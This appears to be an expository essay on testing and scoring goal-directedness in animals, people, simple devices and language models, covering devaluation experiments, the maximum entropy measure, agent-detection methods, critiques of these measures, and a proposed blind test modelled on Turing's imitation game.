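The nearest starting position was 7.6 cm from the cup. When the cup moved half as far as the chick, in the same direction, the chick could reach it by walking 15.2 cm instead of 7.6. When the cup moved twice as far as the chick, a chick that walked 5 cm towards it ended up 12.6 cm away. The chick could then reach the food only by walking 7.6 cm in the other direction, so that the cup caught up from behind.

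In each group, only the cup moved for half the chicks. For the other half, a box moved, carrying the cup and everything else the chick could see. Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute in each trial to reach the food. Hershberger then turned the motor off and gave each chick ten more trials with a stationary cup.

| Trials on which chicks reached the food | Cup moved twice as far | Cup moved half as far |
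|---|---|---|
| Only the cup moved | 35% | 99% |
| All visible surroundings moved | 22% | 94% |
| Motor off, after tests with only the cup moving | 100% | 100% |
| Motor off, after tests with all surroundings moving | 97% | 96% |

Some of the chicks that failed ran after the cup so fast that they slipped and fell. Once the cup stopped moving, the chicks that had failed reached it almost every time, so they were not weak, slow or uninterested. Movement alone did not confuse them either, since the cup also moved for the successful groups. They failed because walking towards the food now drove it away, and most of them did not overcome this in a hundred trials.

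The experiment suggests that it is only partly right to say a chick walks to a stationary cup in order to eat. If the chick had approached because approaching brought food, it should have stopped once approaching took the food away. It kept approaching, so by the animal psychologists' definition the approach was not a goal-directed action. Many would call it a Pavlovian response, meaning that the sight of something associated with food triggers it regardless of what it achieves.

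Hershberger explained the result differently. He was testing William Powers's theory that organisms act to bring what they perceive closer to what they intend to perceive. On this theory, the chick intends to see the cup looming larger, and its legs automatically reduce the difference between what it sees and what it intends to see. When the cup moves twice as far as the chick, the same leg movements increase that difference. The same thing would happen if a thermostat meant for a heater were wired to an air conditioner, because a cold room would switch on the cooling, which would make the room colder and keep the cooling on.

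The chicks may have wanted the food but been unable to change how they pursued it, so their failure doesn't show that they had no goal. The experiment also doesn't show whether their approach depended on the food's current value, because all the chicks were hungry and Hershberger never made the food unpleasant.

Some chicks did learn to reach the food, at least for a while. When only the cup moved, glitter tape on the wall marked where chick and cup would meet. All but one of these chicks managed four successes in a row from the farthest starting position by walking to the tape and then turning to eat. But as they improved, they began to turn too early, and once a chick had turned towards the cup, its approach drove the cup away. Hershberger thought that the food became more tempting as it got closer, as it seems to have done for Köhler's dog at the fence. Some chicks strolled away from the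 cup, pecking at the wall, and then suddenly lunged at the cup as if it were prey.

When all the surroundings moved, walking towards the tape drove the tape away too. One chick in this group, No. 3, still succeeded on 54 of its last 60 trials. It stood sideways with its head up and sidestepped until the tape above the cup was directly in front of it, then lowered its head to eat. Hershberger compares it to a typist using a keyboard with the wrong letters on the keys, which causes trouble only if the typist looks at them. An experimenter who looked only at the group's average would have missed this chick.

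### Overtraining people

If long training turns a rat's actions into habits, it should do the same to people. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported that it did, in a study of only 31 participants. People who had spent three days pressing keys for snacks were less affected by eating their fill of one snack than people who had trained for one day. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes five failed attempts to find such an effect, two of which used Tricomi's task.

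In one experiment, 74 students avoided mild electric shocks to either wrist by pressing a pedal. Some had 2 training trials with each signal and others had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist, told the students, and tested them without further shocks. Responses to the signal for that wrist fell by 74 percentage points on average, and responses to the other signal fell by 2. The experimenters found no clear sign that longer training made the students less flexible.

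A similar experiment used unpleasant noises instead of shocks. Three groups of 24 people completed 4, 48 or 96 trials with each signal, and those who trained longest adjusted about as well as those who had hardly trained. In a third experiment, 43 people earned pictures of coins and then heard that a "stock market crash" had made some of the coins worthless. They did no worse with signals they had seen 160 times than with those they had seen 32 times.

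In the second attempt to repeat Tricomi's result, 51 people pressed buttons for M&Ms and popcorn. Those trained for one day pressed about 2,100 times on average, and those trained for three days about 11,400 times. The participants then ate as much as they wanted of one snack, and the experimenters compared how fast they pressed before and after eating.

| Change in presses per second | One day of training | Three days of training |
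|---|---|---|
| For the snack they still wanted | +0.31 | −0.26 |
| For the snack they had eaten | −1.10 | −1.65 |
| Difference | 1.41 | 1.39 |

The extra 9,300 presses made almost no difference to how well people adjusted. There was modest evidence that the three-day group felt they were pressing more automatically, but this didn't show in their choices.

De Wit and colleagues warn against concluding too much from negative results. More training might have produced habits, and people still responded somewhat for outcomes they no longer wanted. The tasks also differed from the early rat experiments, in which the animal had only one response available. Rats that can choose between two responses tend to remain goal-directed even after long training. Tricomi's participants were lying in a noisy brain scanner, which may have made it harder to think about what they were doing. Stress could also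 affect such experiments: an anxious person might respond habitually from the start, in which case further training would have no effect.

A later paper, *The Degraded Contingency Test Fails to Detect Habit Induction in Humans*, reports three preregistered experiments using the other test. People trained for three days and practised one response four times as often as another. The researchers then reversed the contingency, so that responding prevented the reward. Again, the extra practice didn't make people more likely to keep responding.

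These failures make it risky to infer that someone's behaviour has become habitual just from how often they have repeated it. People may still have habits, and the failures don't show otherwise.

### No goal, or another one

Even when an animal or a person persists, the test can't show why. De Wit and colleagues point out that it defines habit and goal-directed control by contrast with each other, so persistence could come from a stronger habit or from weaker goal-directed control. Suppose that habit contributes 4 presses a minute and the food's current value contributes 6. When the food loses its value, pressing falls from 10 to 4, which is 40 per cent of its earlier rate. If habit's contribution doubles, pressing falls from 14 to 8, and if the goal-directed contribution halves, it falls from 7 to 4. In both cases, 57 per cent remains. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder often persist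 on these tests, and de Wit and colleagues think weaker goal-directed control is the more likely explanation.

Another possibility is that the animal still has the goal but doesn't know that the outcome's value has changed. Rats that have learned to press for pellets while hungry often press just as much when they are full, unless they have previously eaten the pellets while full. They seem to need to learn from experience that the food is less attractive when they are full. Even after long training, a rat may not have learned this, because it may have eaten the pellets hundreds of times but only while hungry.

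A person may also be pursuing something other than the experimenter's reward. Someone who has eaten enough popcorn might keep pressing out of boredom or because the experimenter seems to expect it. Tricomi's participants were told on the first day that they could stop pressing if they didn't want any more of the snacks. The one-day group was tested that same day, but the three-day group was tested two days later. De Wit and colleagues doubt that this delay mattered much, but it could have made the three-day group seem more habitual when they were just more anxious to do as they were told.

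*Kicking the habit* (2018) raises a related problem for earlier studies by de Wit and others. Further tests showed that people knew about outcomes, and that this knowledge could have controlled their apparently habitual responses. Those responses might therefore have been goal-directed.

These alternative goals were named after the fact, so each needs its own test. An experimenter who thinks that people are pressing to please her can change that outcome too, for example by leaving the room and letting a computer run the test. If they stop pressing, she has found a goal, though not the one she first suspected. If they keep pressing whatever outcome she changes, habit becomes a better explanation.

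A habit and a goal can also coexist. When Piaget's infants reach for the wrong place, they may be acting out of habit while still wanting the toy. The tests assess a particular response in particular circumstances, so failing one doesn't show that the animal has no goals.

### Systems the tests cannot judge

Both tests assume that the system can learn that an action produces an outcome, and later that the outcome or its connection to the action has changed. The thermostat can't do this. With its heater disconnected, it carries on like an animal with a strong habit, but without having learned anything that it could ignore. The tests apply even less to the ball in the bowl, since nothing can make the bottom of the bowl better or worse for it.

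The experimenter must also be able to separate the outcome from its cue, as in the maze with tones and food. Adams and Dickinson could leave the lever in place and withhold the pellets. With the bacterium, the sugar is both the cue and the food, so withholding the food also removes the cue. She could use an attractant that the cell can't eat, but a single cell probably couldn't learn to avoid it even if it came with poison. Its failure to learn wouldn't settle whether the cell has a goal in the organisational theorists' sense.

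The same goes for much unlearned behaviour in animals. A snake's strike at a frog may depend very little on what the snake has learned about striking, but we might still want to say the snake is trying to catch the frog. The psychologists' definition suits learned actions, but it would be a mistake to treat it as a definition of goals in general.

A short computer program could pass the devaluation test perfectly. It would store which button produces which outcome, look up the outcome's current value and press the button only if that value is high. Few people would say that the program cared about the outcome. On the organisational account, it would have no purpose of its own, like the thermostat.

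As the identical-state argument implies, an exact duplicate of a trained rat would also pass, even though it had never touched a lever or eaten a pellet.

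## Scoring goal-directedness from behaviour

The tests from animal learning work only on systems that can learn. But an observer can check, for any system, whether assuming a goal helps predict what it does. This is Dennett's intentional stance, and several researchers have turned it into a score. They predict the behaviour once as the pursuit of a goal and once with a null model. The more the goal improves the prediction, the higher the system scores for goal-directedness.

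A logarithm measures the improvement. Suppose one observer expects an animal in a maze to go to the food with probability 0.9, while another ignores the food and gives each of the two arms 0.5. When the animal goes to the food, the first observer gains log₂(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.85 bits on the second. When it goes the other way, she loses log₂(0.5/0.1) ≈ 2.32 bits. If the animal does go to the food on 90 per cent of trials, her average gain is

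0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32 ≈ 0.53 bits

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and 1 bit is 0.693 nats, so the same gain is 0.37 nats.

### Whether a useful description is a real one

One worry is that this makes goals a mere convenience. An observer who knew the position of every particle could predict the animal's behaviour without mentioning food. If only observers who know less need the goal, it seems to be part of their description rather than a property of the animal.

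Dennett replied to this charge in his 1991 essay "Real Patterns". He held that data contain a real pattern if some exact description of them is shorter than a list of every item, whether or not anyone has found that description. If the animal makes 1,000 choices, listing them takes 1,000 bits, but someone who knows where the food was needs only about 470 bits to record which choices were mistakes. If stating the goal takes fewer than about 530 bits, the description that uses the goal is shorter, and it would be even if nobody had watched the animal.

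Dennett accepted that two observers might find different patterns in the same data. One might prefer a simple description with many errors, and the other a complicated one with few. He didn't think there had to be a further fact about which was right. This gives observers some freedom in attributing goals, but doesn't let them attribute any goal they like to any behaviour.

His reply also helps with the ball in the covered bowl, whose goal seemed to be reaching the middle. Its motion still has a short description without goals, in terms of the slope and gravity, even though the cloth hides it from the observer. A fair score would therefore compare the goal-based description with the best possible null model, not just the best one the observer knows. Nobody can search every null model, so each method can test only some of them.

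### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares goals with simple mechanical rules as explanations of behaviour. A device turns inputs directly into outputs, as in "if there is a wall ahead, turn right". An agent chooses the actions that best serve its utility function in its surroundings. The paper illustrates the difference with three of Dennett's examples. Newtonian physics explains a falling stone better than a goal does, because wanting to reach the ground wouldn't explain why the stone follows a parabola. A thermostat is about equally easy to describe either way. The network that proposed moves for AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is very hard to describe mechanically because it consists of a huge number of numerical weights, but it is easy to describe as wanting to win.

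Their method has four steps.

1. List the possible devices and give each a weight, so that the weights add up to 1.
2. Do the same for the possible goals.
3. Calculate how probable each device makes the observed actions, and take the weighted average, *M*<sub>d</sub>. Do the same for the goals to get *M*<sub>g</sub>.
4. Starting from even odds, use Bayes' theorem to find the probability that the system is an agent:

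*P*(agent) = *M*<sub>g</sub> / (*M*<sub>g</sub> + *M*<sub>d</sub>)

They tried this on a triangle that moved around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons, which were the possible goals. The possible devices chose each move based on what was in front of the triangle and which way it had last moved. Both kinds of system could make mistakes at an unknown rate.

Suppose the triangle takes ten steps, and at each step only one of its four moves is best for reaching a certain balloon. If it makes the best move every time, the goal of reaching that balloon gives the path a probability of 1/11. With four equally likely balloons, *M*<sub>g</sub> is at least 1/44. If the device meets the same situation at every step, *M*<sub>d</sub> is 1/286. If it instead meets five situations twice each, and makes the same move both times in each, *M*<sub>d</sub> falls to 1/100,000, because the device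 needs a separate rule for each situation. The odds in favour of an agent are therefore at least 6.5 to 1 in the first case and more than 2,000 to 1 in the second.

The table gives their results for six paths. Each number is the negative natural logarithm of the path's probability, so lower is better, and a difference of 1 changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7.

| Path | Device | Agent | Better description |
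|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Heads for one balloon, then goes to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, narrowly |

These verdicts fit most people's intuitions, but they depend on what the lists contain. For the fifth path, Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally. Without these changes, the agent's figure was 92.1, and the device would have scored better. If "follow the walls" had been among the goals, the fourth path might have been attributed to an agent.

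The method also assumes that one of its two descriptions is right, even when both are poor. In the last row, the calculation gave a 92 per cent probability that the randomly moving triangle was a device, because that description scored better than the other. But giving each of the four moves a probability of 1/4 would have scored 100 × ln 4 ≈ 138.6, which is better than both.

The method also penalises an agent explanation for describing the goal, but not for working out how to reach it. Orseau and colleagues consider including every device that a computer program could express, weighted by the length of its program. One could then rewrite any agent as a device by adding a planner, so describing it by its goal could shorten the description by at most the length of that planner. To limit such rewriting, they suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run. Nearly everything might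 then look like an agent, so they also suggest a heavier penalty for complicated goals. These adjustments are reasonable, but Orseau and colleagues accept that the resulting probability is subjective.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, use a simpler null model, which chooses at random. In their first example, a mouse is in the middle of a small grid, and cheese is equally likely to be on its left or right. The mouse can see the cheese and moves left or right.

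To score the mouse, we need to know what a mouse that wanted cheese would do. Such a mouse could still make mistakes, so MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of success at reaching the cheese. For each level, they take the most random behaviour that achieves it, which assumes nothing about the mouse beyond its goal and its level of success. Entropy measures randomness, so the measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG.

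Write *π* for the system's policy, meaning the probability of each action in each situation, and *U* for the utility function. Let *m* be any of the maximum entropy policies for *U*, and *n* the number of options at a decision *D*. Then

MEG<sub>*U*</sub>(*π*) = max<sub>*m*</sub> E<sub>*π*</sub>[ Σ<sub>*D*</sub> ( log *m*(*D* | situation) − log(1/*n*) ) ]

The sum runs over all the system's decisions, and E<sub>*π*</sub> is the average over what happens when the system follows its own policy. The formula is the gain from the opening example, computed using the policy *m* that predicts the system best.

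For a single decision, *m* chooses option *d* with probability proportional to e^(*βU*(*d*)), where *β* measures how reliably *m* pursues the goal. At *β* = 0, *m* chooses uniformly at random, and as *β* grows, its probability of choosing the best option approaches 1.

Suppose the cheese is worth 1, missing it is worth −1, and the mouse goes to the cheese 90 per cent of the time. Then *m* goes to the cheese with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2*β*)), which equals 0.9 when *β* = ln 3 ≈ 1.10. The score is

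0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.325 + 0.693 ≈ 0.37 nats, or 0.53 bits

No other *β* gives a higher score. A model that assigned success a probability of 99 per cent would score only 0.22 nats, because each mistake would lower its score sharply, and one that assigned it 60 per cent would score 0.14. For a mouse that succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the same calculation gives 0.19 nats, matching the figure from MacDermott and colleagues. A mouse that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that always succeeds scores 0.69 nats, or 1 bit.

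When a system makes several decisions in a row, the value of each decision depends on later ones. In this case, MacDermott and colleagues find *β* as follows.

1. Start with a guess for *β*.
2. Work backwards from the last decision, calculating the value *Q* of each option as its immediate utility plus an allowance for what follows:

*Q*<sub>*t*</sub> = E[ *U*<sub>*t*</sub> + (1/*β*) log Σ e^(*βQ*<sub>*t*+1</sub>) ]

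3. Let the model choose each option with a probability proportional to e^(*βQ*).
4. Compare how much utility the system and the model obtain on average. If the system obtains more, raise *β*. If it obtains less, lower *β*.
5. Repeat until the two match, then calculate the score.

The mouse's average utility is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A model with *β* near 0 has an average utility near 0, so the procedure raises *β* until the model's average utility is also 0.8, which happens at *β* = 1.10. The quality of the prediction has a single peak as *β* varies, so the procedure can't get stuck at a lower peak. If the goal is unknown, a second procedure adjusts the utility function as well as *β*. It can miss the best utility function, so it gives only a lower bound on the goal-directedness score.

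### Properties and experiments

MacDermott and colleagues prove three basic properties of the score:

- Multiplying all utilities by the same non-zero number, or adding a constant, doesn't change it. This matters because the units of utility are arbitrary. A cruder method that fixed *β* at 1 would give the perfect mouse a different score if its cheese were worth 2 and missing it −2.
- It is never below 0, which is the score of a system that chooses at random. It is never above the sum of log *n* over all decisions, which a system reaches if it always takes the only best option.
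- It is 0 for any outcome that the system can't affect.

They also prove that if a system's decisions can affect a later outcome only through some intermediate state, the system scores at least as high for goals about the intermediate state as for goals about the outcome. An observer who suspects that an animal is working towards something next week can therefore look for evidence in how its actions affect conditions tomorrow.

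MacDermott and colleagues ran their experiments in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in one corner and has to reach another without entering the cliff squares between them. It gains 10 points at the target corner, loses 10 on a cliff square and loses 1 on any other square. With probability 0.3, the wind blows it one square further towards the cliff. In the first experiment, the agent was made to act at random some of the time. As the share of random actions rose from 10 to 50 per cent, its goal-directedness score fell from 2.4 to 0.2 nats for the actual goal, and from 26.1 to 2.9 nats for the best goal the search could find.

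The large gap between 2.4 and 26.1 may arise because the maximum entropy model assigns low probability to serious mistakes, whereas an agent that moves at random near a cliff makes some very serious ones. If so, a system can have the goal in question and still score poorly because it makes mistakes that the model treats as unlikely.

In the second experiment, the agent acted optimally, but the goal covered between one and four squares. MacDermott and colleagues expected the score to fall as the goal became easier to reach, because success would then be weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it.

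| Squares in the goal | Score for the actual goal (nats) | Score for the best goal found (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the actual goal did fall overall, although it rose slightly at the end. The other score stayed high because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so it looked like an agent whose goal was to reach only those. In the first row, the search found a goal that scored lower than the actual one, which shows that the search gives only a lower bound.

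### How the goals and options change the score

The score depends heavily on how the observer sets up the problem. The following cases all follow from the definition.

| Behaviour | Goal considered | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to the cheese 90% of the time | Getting cheese | 0.53 |
| Goes away from the cheese 90% of the time | Getting cheese | 0.53 |
| Always goes left; cheese is on the left half the time | Getting cheese | 0 |
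| Always goes left; cheese is on the left half the time | Being on the left | 1 |
| Always goes left; cheese is on the left 90% of the time | Getting cheese | 0.53 |
| Always picks the one arm in four with cheese | Getting cheese | 2 |
| Always picks one of the two arms in four with cheese | Getting cheese | 1 |

The positive score in the second row is intentional. MacDermott and colleagues wanted to measure how unlikely it is that the mouse's results are an accident, and a mouse that nearly always avoids cheese isn't behaving accidentally. They note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

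The fifth row is more worrying because this mouse ignores the cheese but gets the same score as the mouse in the first row. The scores match because the cheese is usually where it was going anyway. The mutual information between its choices and the cheese's position would be 0. An experimenter can avoid the problem by putting the cheese on each side equally often. More generally, MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score describes behaviour only in the situations that actually occur.

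If the observer may propose goals about the system's own actions, any system that behaves predictably can get the highest score, just as one of the 1,024 goals always fitted the path through the maze. MacDermott and colleagues therefore let the observer choose which outcomes the goal may concern, and recommend leaving out the system's actions. They say, for example, that scoring a language model on goals about the text it produces would not be very informative. But if the observer chooses too narrowly, a system can score 0 because its real goal concerns something nobody measured.

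Random choice is also a very weak null model, so a high MEG score rules out chance but not a simple mechanism. If an observer counts rolling left and rolling right as options for the ball in the bowl, the ball scores a full bit because it always rolls towards the bottom. A mouse that always finds the cheese gets the same score. Orseau and colleagues' comparison would treat the ball more sensibly, because "roll down the slope" counts as a simple device.

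### Systems that would adapt

Both scores depend on what a system does, so a system can score as goal-directed by luck. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) give the example of a rock that happens to be the ideal size to block a pipe, but whose size wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. They also object that Orseau and colleagues' approach can't work for a system that makes a single two-way choice, because the description of that choice is already too short for a goal to shorten it.

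They propose that agents are systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. Their example is a mouse on ice, in the middle of three squares. It moves the way it intends with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of finding the cheese is

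0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If the mouse tries to go left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.30. If the ice changes so that the mouse slips three times out of four, the two chances swap, and a mouse that knows about the change and wants the cheese should try to go left.

One such change of behaviour isn't enough to show that the mouse is goal-directed, because slippery ice might just make it nervous. Kenton and colleagues add two checks. In each, the experimenter breaks one of the links between the mouse's choice and the cheese, and lets the mouse learn that the link is broken.

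- She makes the mouse's position independent of its choice. If the mouse was adapting in order to get the cheese, it should stop responding to where the cheese is likely to be.
- She makes getting the cheese independent of the mouse's position. If the mouse cared about its position only as a means to the cheese, it should stop responding to how slippery the ice is.

Their algorithm uses the results to work out which variables are decisions, which are goals and which are only means. They prove that it does so correctly under fairly strong assumptions, including that the experimenter can change every link and that the agents always respond in the best possible way. Hershberger's chicks would not have met the second of these assumptions, since most of them kept walking towards food that moved away, although they may well have wanted it.

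The definition also excludes the thermostat. If someone replaces its heater with a cooler, the thermostat doesn't adapt. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known it would control a cooler, so Kenton and colleagues say that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They make the same distinction for AI systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The training process would have produced a different program in a different environment, but the finished program usually can't adapt. Similarly, the bacterium's lineage can adapt to new cues, while a single cell mostly can't.

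MacDermott and colleagues criticise Kenton and colleagues' approach because someone has to label certain variables as mechanisms, such as the slipperiness of the ice. They show that the same mouse can be described with or without these labels, and that the algorithm finds an agent only when they are included. The algorithm also gives a yes or no answer, while a score would allow degrees. But they admit that their own score, MEG, may no longer apply when circumstances change, which Kenton and colleagues do test. They suggest recalculating MEG after each change. For example, a mouse that always goes left would score 0 for getting cheese if the cheese were on each side equally often.

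### The case against measuring goals

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no method of scoring goal-directedness from behaviour measures an objective property. They think a score measures only how well a system fits the model someone has chosen for it.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples concern goals that no action can affect. If there is no cheese in the grid, a mouse searching for it can't do better than one wandering at random. If a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it goes, every choice is equally good for reaching the black hole. In both cases the mouse has a MEG score of 0, which they say makes all behaviours equally goal-directed. A defender of MEG can accept this, because behaviour provides no evidence about a goal that it can't affect. MacDermott and colleagues describe the score as measuring evidence, and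 warn that a lack of evidence doesn't show a lack of goals. The mouse in the empty grid may still want cheese, but testing this would require adding cheese to the grid.

Rajcic and Søgaard's argument about precision is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, some protein or an end to its hunger. Each of these goals could be specified in more and more detail, and they see no general way to choose between the versions. An experimenter can separate any two goals by setting up a choice where they lead to different actions, for instance with cream cheese in one arm and a boiled egg in the other. But she can only test a finite number of goals, so a score can at most favour one goal over the others she has considered, as is true of tests of most scientific hypotheses.

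MEG is harder to calculate when animals respond to each other, as two mice might when both smell the cheese. MEG requires a causal diagram without loops, but each mouse's decision affects the other's. Methods from game theory can handle this, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. A simpler approach is to hold one mouse's policy fixed and treat that mouse as part of the other's surroundings. That may be good enough for scoring a short recording, but not for two mice that keep adapting to each other.

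Looking for the goal inside the system might avoid these problems. Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera trained a program, called a probe, to recognise goal-directedness from a neural network's internal activity. Rajcic and Søgaard object that different systems may pursue the same goal by completely different internal means, and that a goal may depend on things outside the system. They imagine a mouse that is searching for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow.

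Rajcic and Søgaard support this objection with an experiment. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained probes to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance. This is a useful warning, but sorting points into two groups is a poor example of pursuing a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard also admit that the probes may have been unsuited to the job, and a probe trained on a network's activity as it runs has different information from one trained on its weights.

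More broadly, Rajcic and Søgaard object that researchers cite Dennett, for whom a goal is part of a useful interpretation, and then treat their scores as measurements of something inside the system. This is a fair criticism of some uses of the scores, but it doesn't show that the scores are subjective. Once an observer has chosen the possible goals, the options and the null model, how much the goal improves prediction is a fact about the system's behaviour, and the kind of fact Dennett meant by a real pattern. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to treating the scores as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions. They would prefer to watch how goal-directed behaviour develops in realistic simulations with several agents, but an observer would still have to decide what counts as persistence in a simulation.

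### Scores for language models

Language models raise the old problem of separating trying from succeeding. MEG measures how well a goal predicts what a system does, so a system that tries hard but lacks the necessary skill gets a low score. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, instead compare a model's performance with what it could have achieved by fully using its abilities:

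GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

On this measure, the patient with cerebellar disease could score 1 while spilling the water, if he was using all the control he had.

Everitt and colleagues asked eight models to build towers from three to five imaginary blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, with a typical error of 10 per cent each time. To find out how well a model could measure, Everitt and colleagues also had it estimate a single block's height in a separate task. They then simulated the towers it would have built if it had measured equally well in the tower task. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, full use of the model's ability would give 17 cm, and its actual towers average 16.5 cm. Its score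 is then (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75.

The tests, run in March and April 2025, covered models ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, measured each block once, noted that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse.

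The models ranked in roughly the same order across four different tasks, which suggests the score reflects something general about them. But a model may score low only because it was also pursuing another goal. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short, which would discourage repeated measuring. The method also assumes that a small task needs less motivation than a large one. Much more capable models have appeared since, so these results may not apply to current systems.

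Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combine behavioural tests with probes. They tested OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-OSS-20B on grids where it had to reach a goal square one move at a time. The model made an optimal move less often on larger grids and grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

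They also added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, it still picked up the useless key on 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. In another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal, one with a useless key on it. The model picked up the key on 67 per cent of runs. It may have learned from other games and stories that keys are worth having. A score based only on the goal square would count its detours as random errors, even though many of them led towards the key.

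The probes recovered a rough map of the grid from the language model's internal activity, including the model's own position and the goal's. They also recovered some of its next few moves, although Rajcic and Søgaard got a negative result with simpler networks. But the map doesn't show that the model is trying to reach the goal, because an agent that wanted to avoid the goal square would also need to know where the square was. To show that the model uses the map to reach the goal, an experimenter could change the stored location of the goal and see whether the model heads for the new location.

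## A blind test modelled on Turing's

Someone scoring a mouse and a marble for goal-directedness usually knows which is which, and this can affect the goals and null models they think of trying. Alan Turing had a similar problem with thinking machines and solved it by hiding the machine from the judge.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a test he called the imitation game. He didn't want to start by defining "machine" and "think", because he thought that relying on ordinary usage would amount to settling the question with a Gallup poll. In the game, an interrogator sits apart from a man and a woman, knows them only as X and Y, and asks questions to work out which is which. They type their answers so that their voices don't give them away. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then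 asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

A test for goals could use the same arrangement. A judge would compare a system that may have a goal with one that has none, from their behaviour alone and without knowing which was which. Unlike Turing's machine, which does well if the interrogator can't tell it from a person, a system with a goal should do well if the judge *can* tell it from one without. So a careless judge, who helps the machine in Turing's game, would put a system that really had a goal at a disadvantage.

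### The test that Walker and Cronin promised

Sara Walker and Lee Cronin, the scientists behind assembly theory, set out to produce such a test. According to Walker's curriculum vitae, their project, "Goal-Directed Outcomes in Complex Chemical Systems", was due to run from November 2021 to October 2024 with about $1.36 million from the John Templeton Foundation. The foundation's examples of what the project would explain are a bacterium swimming towards food and the development of an embryo. The promised results included a new theory of what life is and an "experimentally validated 'Turing Test' for Goal-Directedness" that could identify goal-directed behaviour in nature. Cronin, Krasnogor and colleagues had already borrowed Turing's idea in *The imitation game* (2006) for a computational and chemical approach to recognising life.

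A web search found no published test of goal-directedness from the project, and the foundation's description lists no publications. The team may have published a test under another name or in a later paper.

In an undated call for research proposals, the John Templeton Foundation asks for a "Turing test" that would work on several kinds of system. It lists seven kinds, with examples ranging from embryos to thermostats and hurricanes. The call draws two distinctions that a test might detect. The first is between a reflex, such as a knee jerk, and a flexible response, such as a homing torpedo's when its target moves. The second is between flexible systems that seem to follow fixed rules, such as a moth circling a light, and those that want something and have to choose their tactics, such as a cat stalking a mouse.

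The call also describes goal-directed systems, such as the immune system, in which individuals fail constantly and only the population succeeds. A tester would have to treat the whole population as the candidate, because a single immune cell might appear to have no goal.

### One way to build it

The version below is a construction meant to show how a blind test might work. None of the researchers mentioned here has proposed it.

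1. The experimenter writes down the candidate's supposed goal, its boundary and the time limit, as she did for the bacterium in the two-armed chamber.
2. She records the candidate's behaviour and fits a model to the record. The model may use what the candidate senses and what it has recently done, but it may not represent the goal or work out which actions would lead there. This model is the imitator.
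3. She starts the candidate and the imitator in the same macrostate. For a mouse, this might mean at the same fork in a maze and equally long after its last meal.
4. An assistant tosses a coin to decide which of them the judge will know as X and which as Y. The judge sees only two dots moving on two identical screens.
5. The judge may disturb either system or change its outcomes, choosing from an agreed list. She might block a path, move the cheese or make the cheese worthless. The assistant makes the same kind of change in the real maze or the simulated one.
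6. The judge says which of the two has the stated goal.
7. They repeat this with a fresh candidate and a fresh imitator each time. The score is the proportion of correct answers minus one half.

The screens serve the same purpose as the typed answers in Turing's test. A simulated mouse may react faster than a real one, so the assistant should also delay both displays enough to hide the difference.

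The two systems share only a macrostate because, by the identical-state argument, any judge could only guess if they matched in every particle. The test applies the measurement half of Froese and colleagues' participation criterion, but it can't rule out a sufficient physiological explanation for the difference.

### How many trials the judge needs

Suppose the judge has to be right in at least 15 of 20 trials to pass. If she guesses, all 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences of right and wrong answers are equally likely, and 21,700 of them contain at least 15 right answers, so she passes about 2 per cent of the time. The table gives the pass rates for better judges.

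| Trials in which the judge is right, on average | Chance of at least 15 right out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 2% |
| 60% | 13% |
| 70% | 42% |
| 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 99% |

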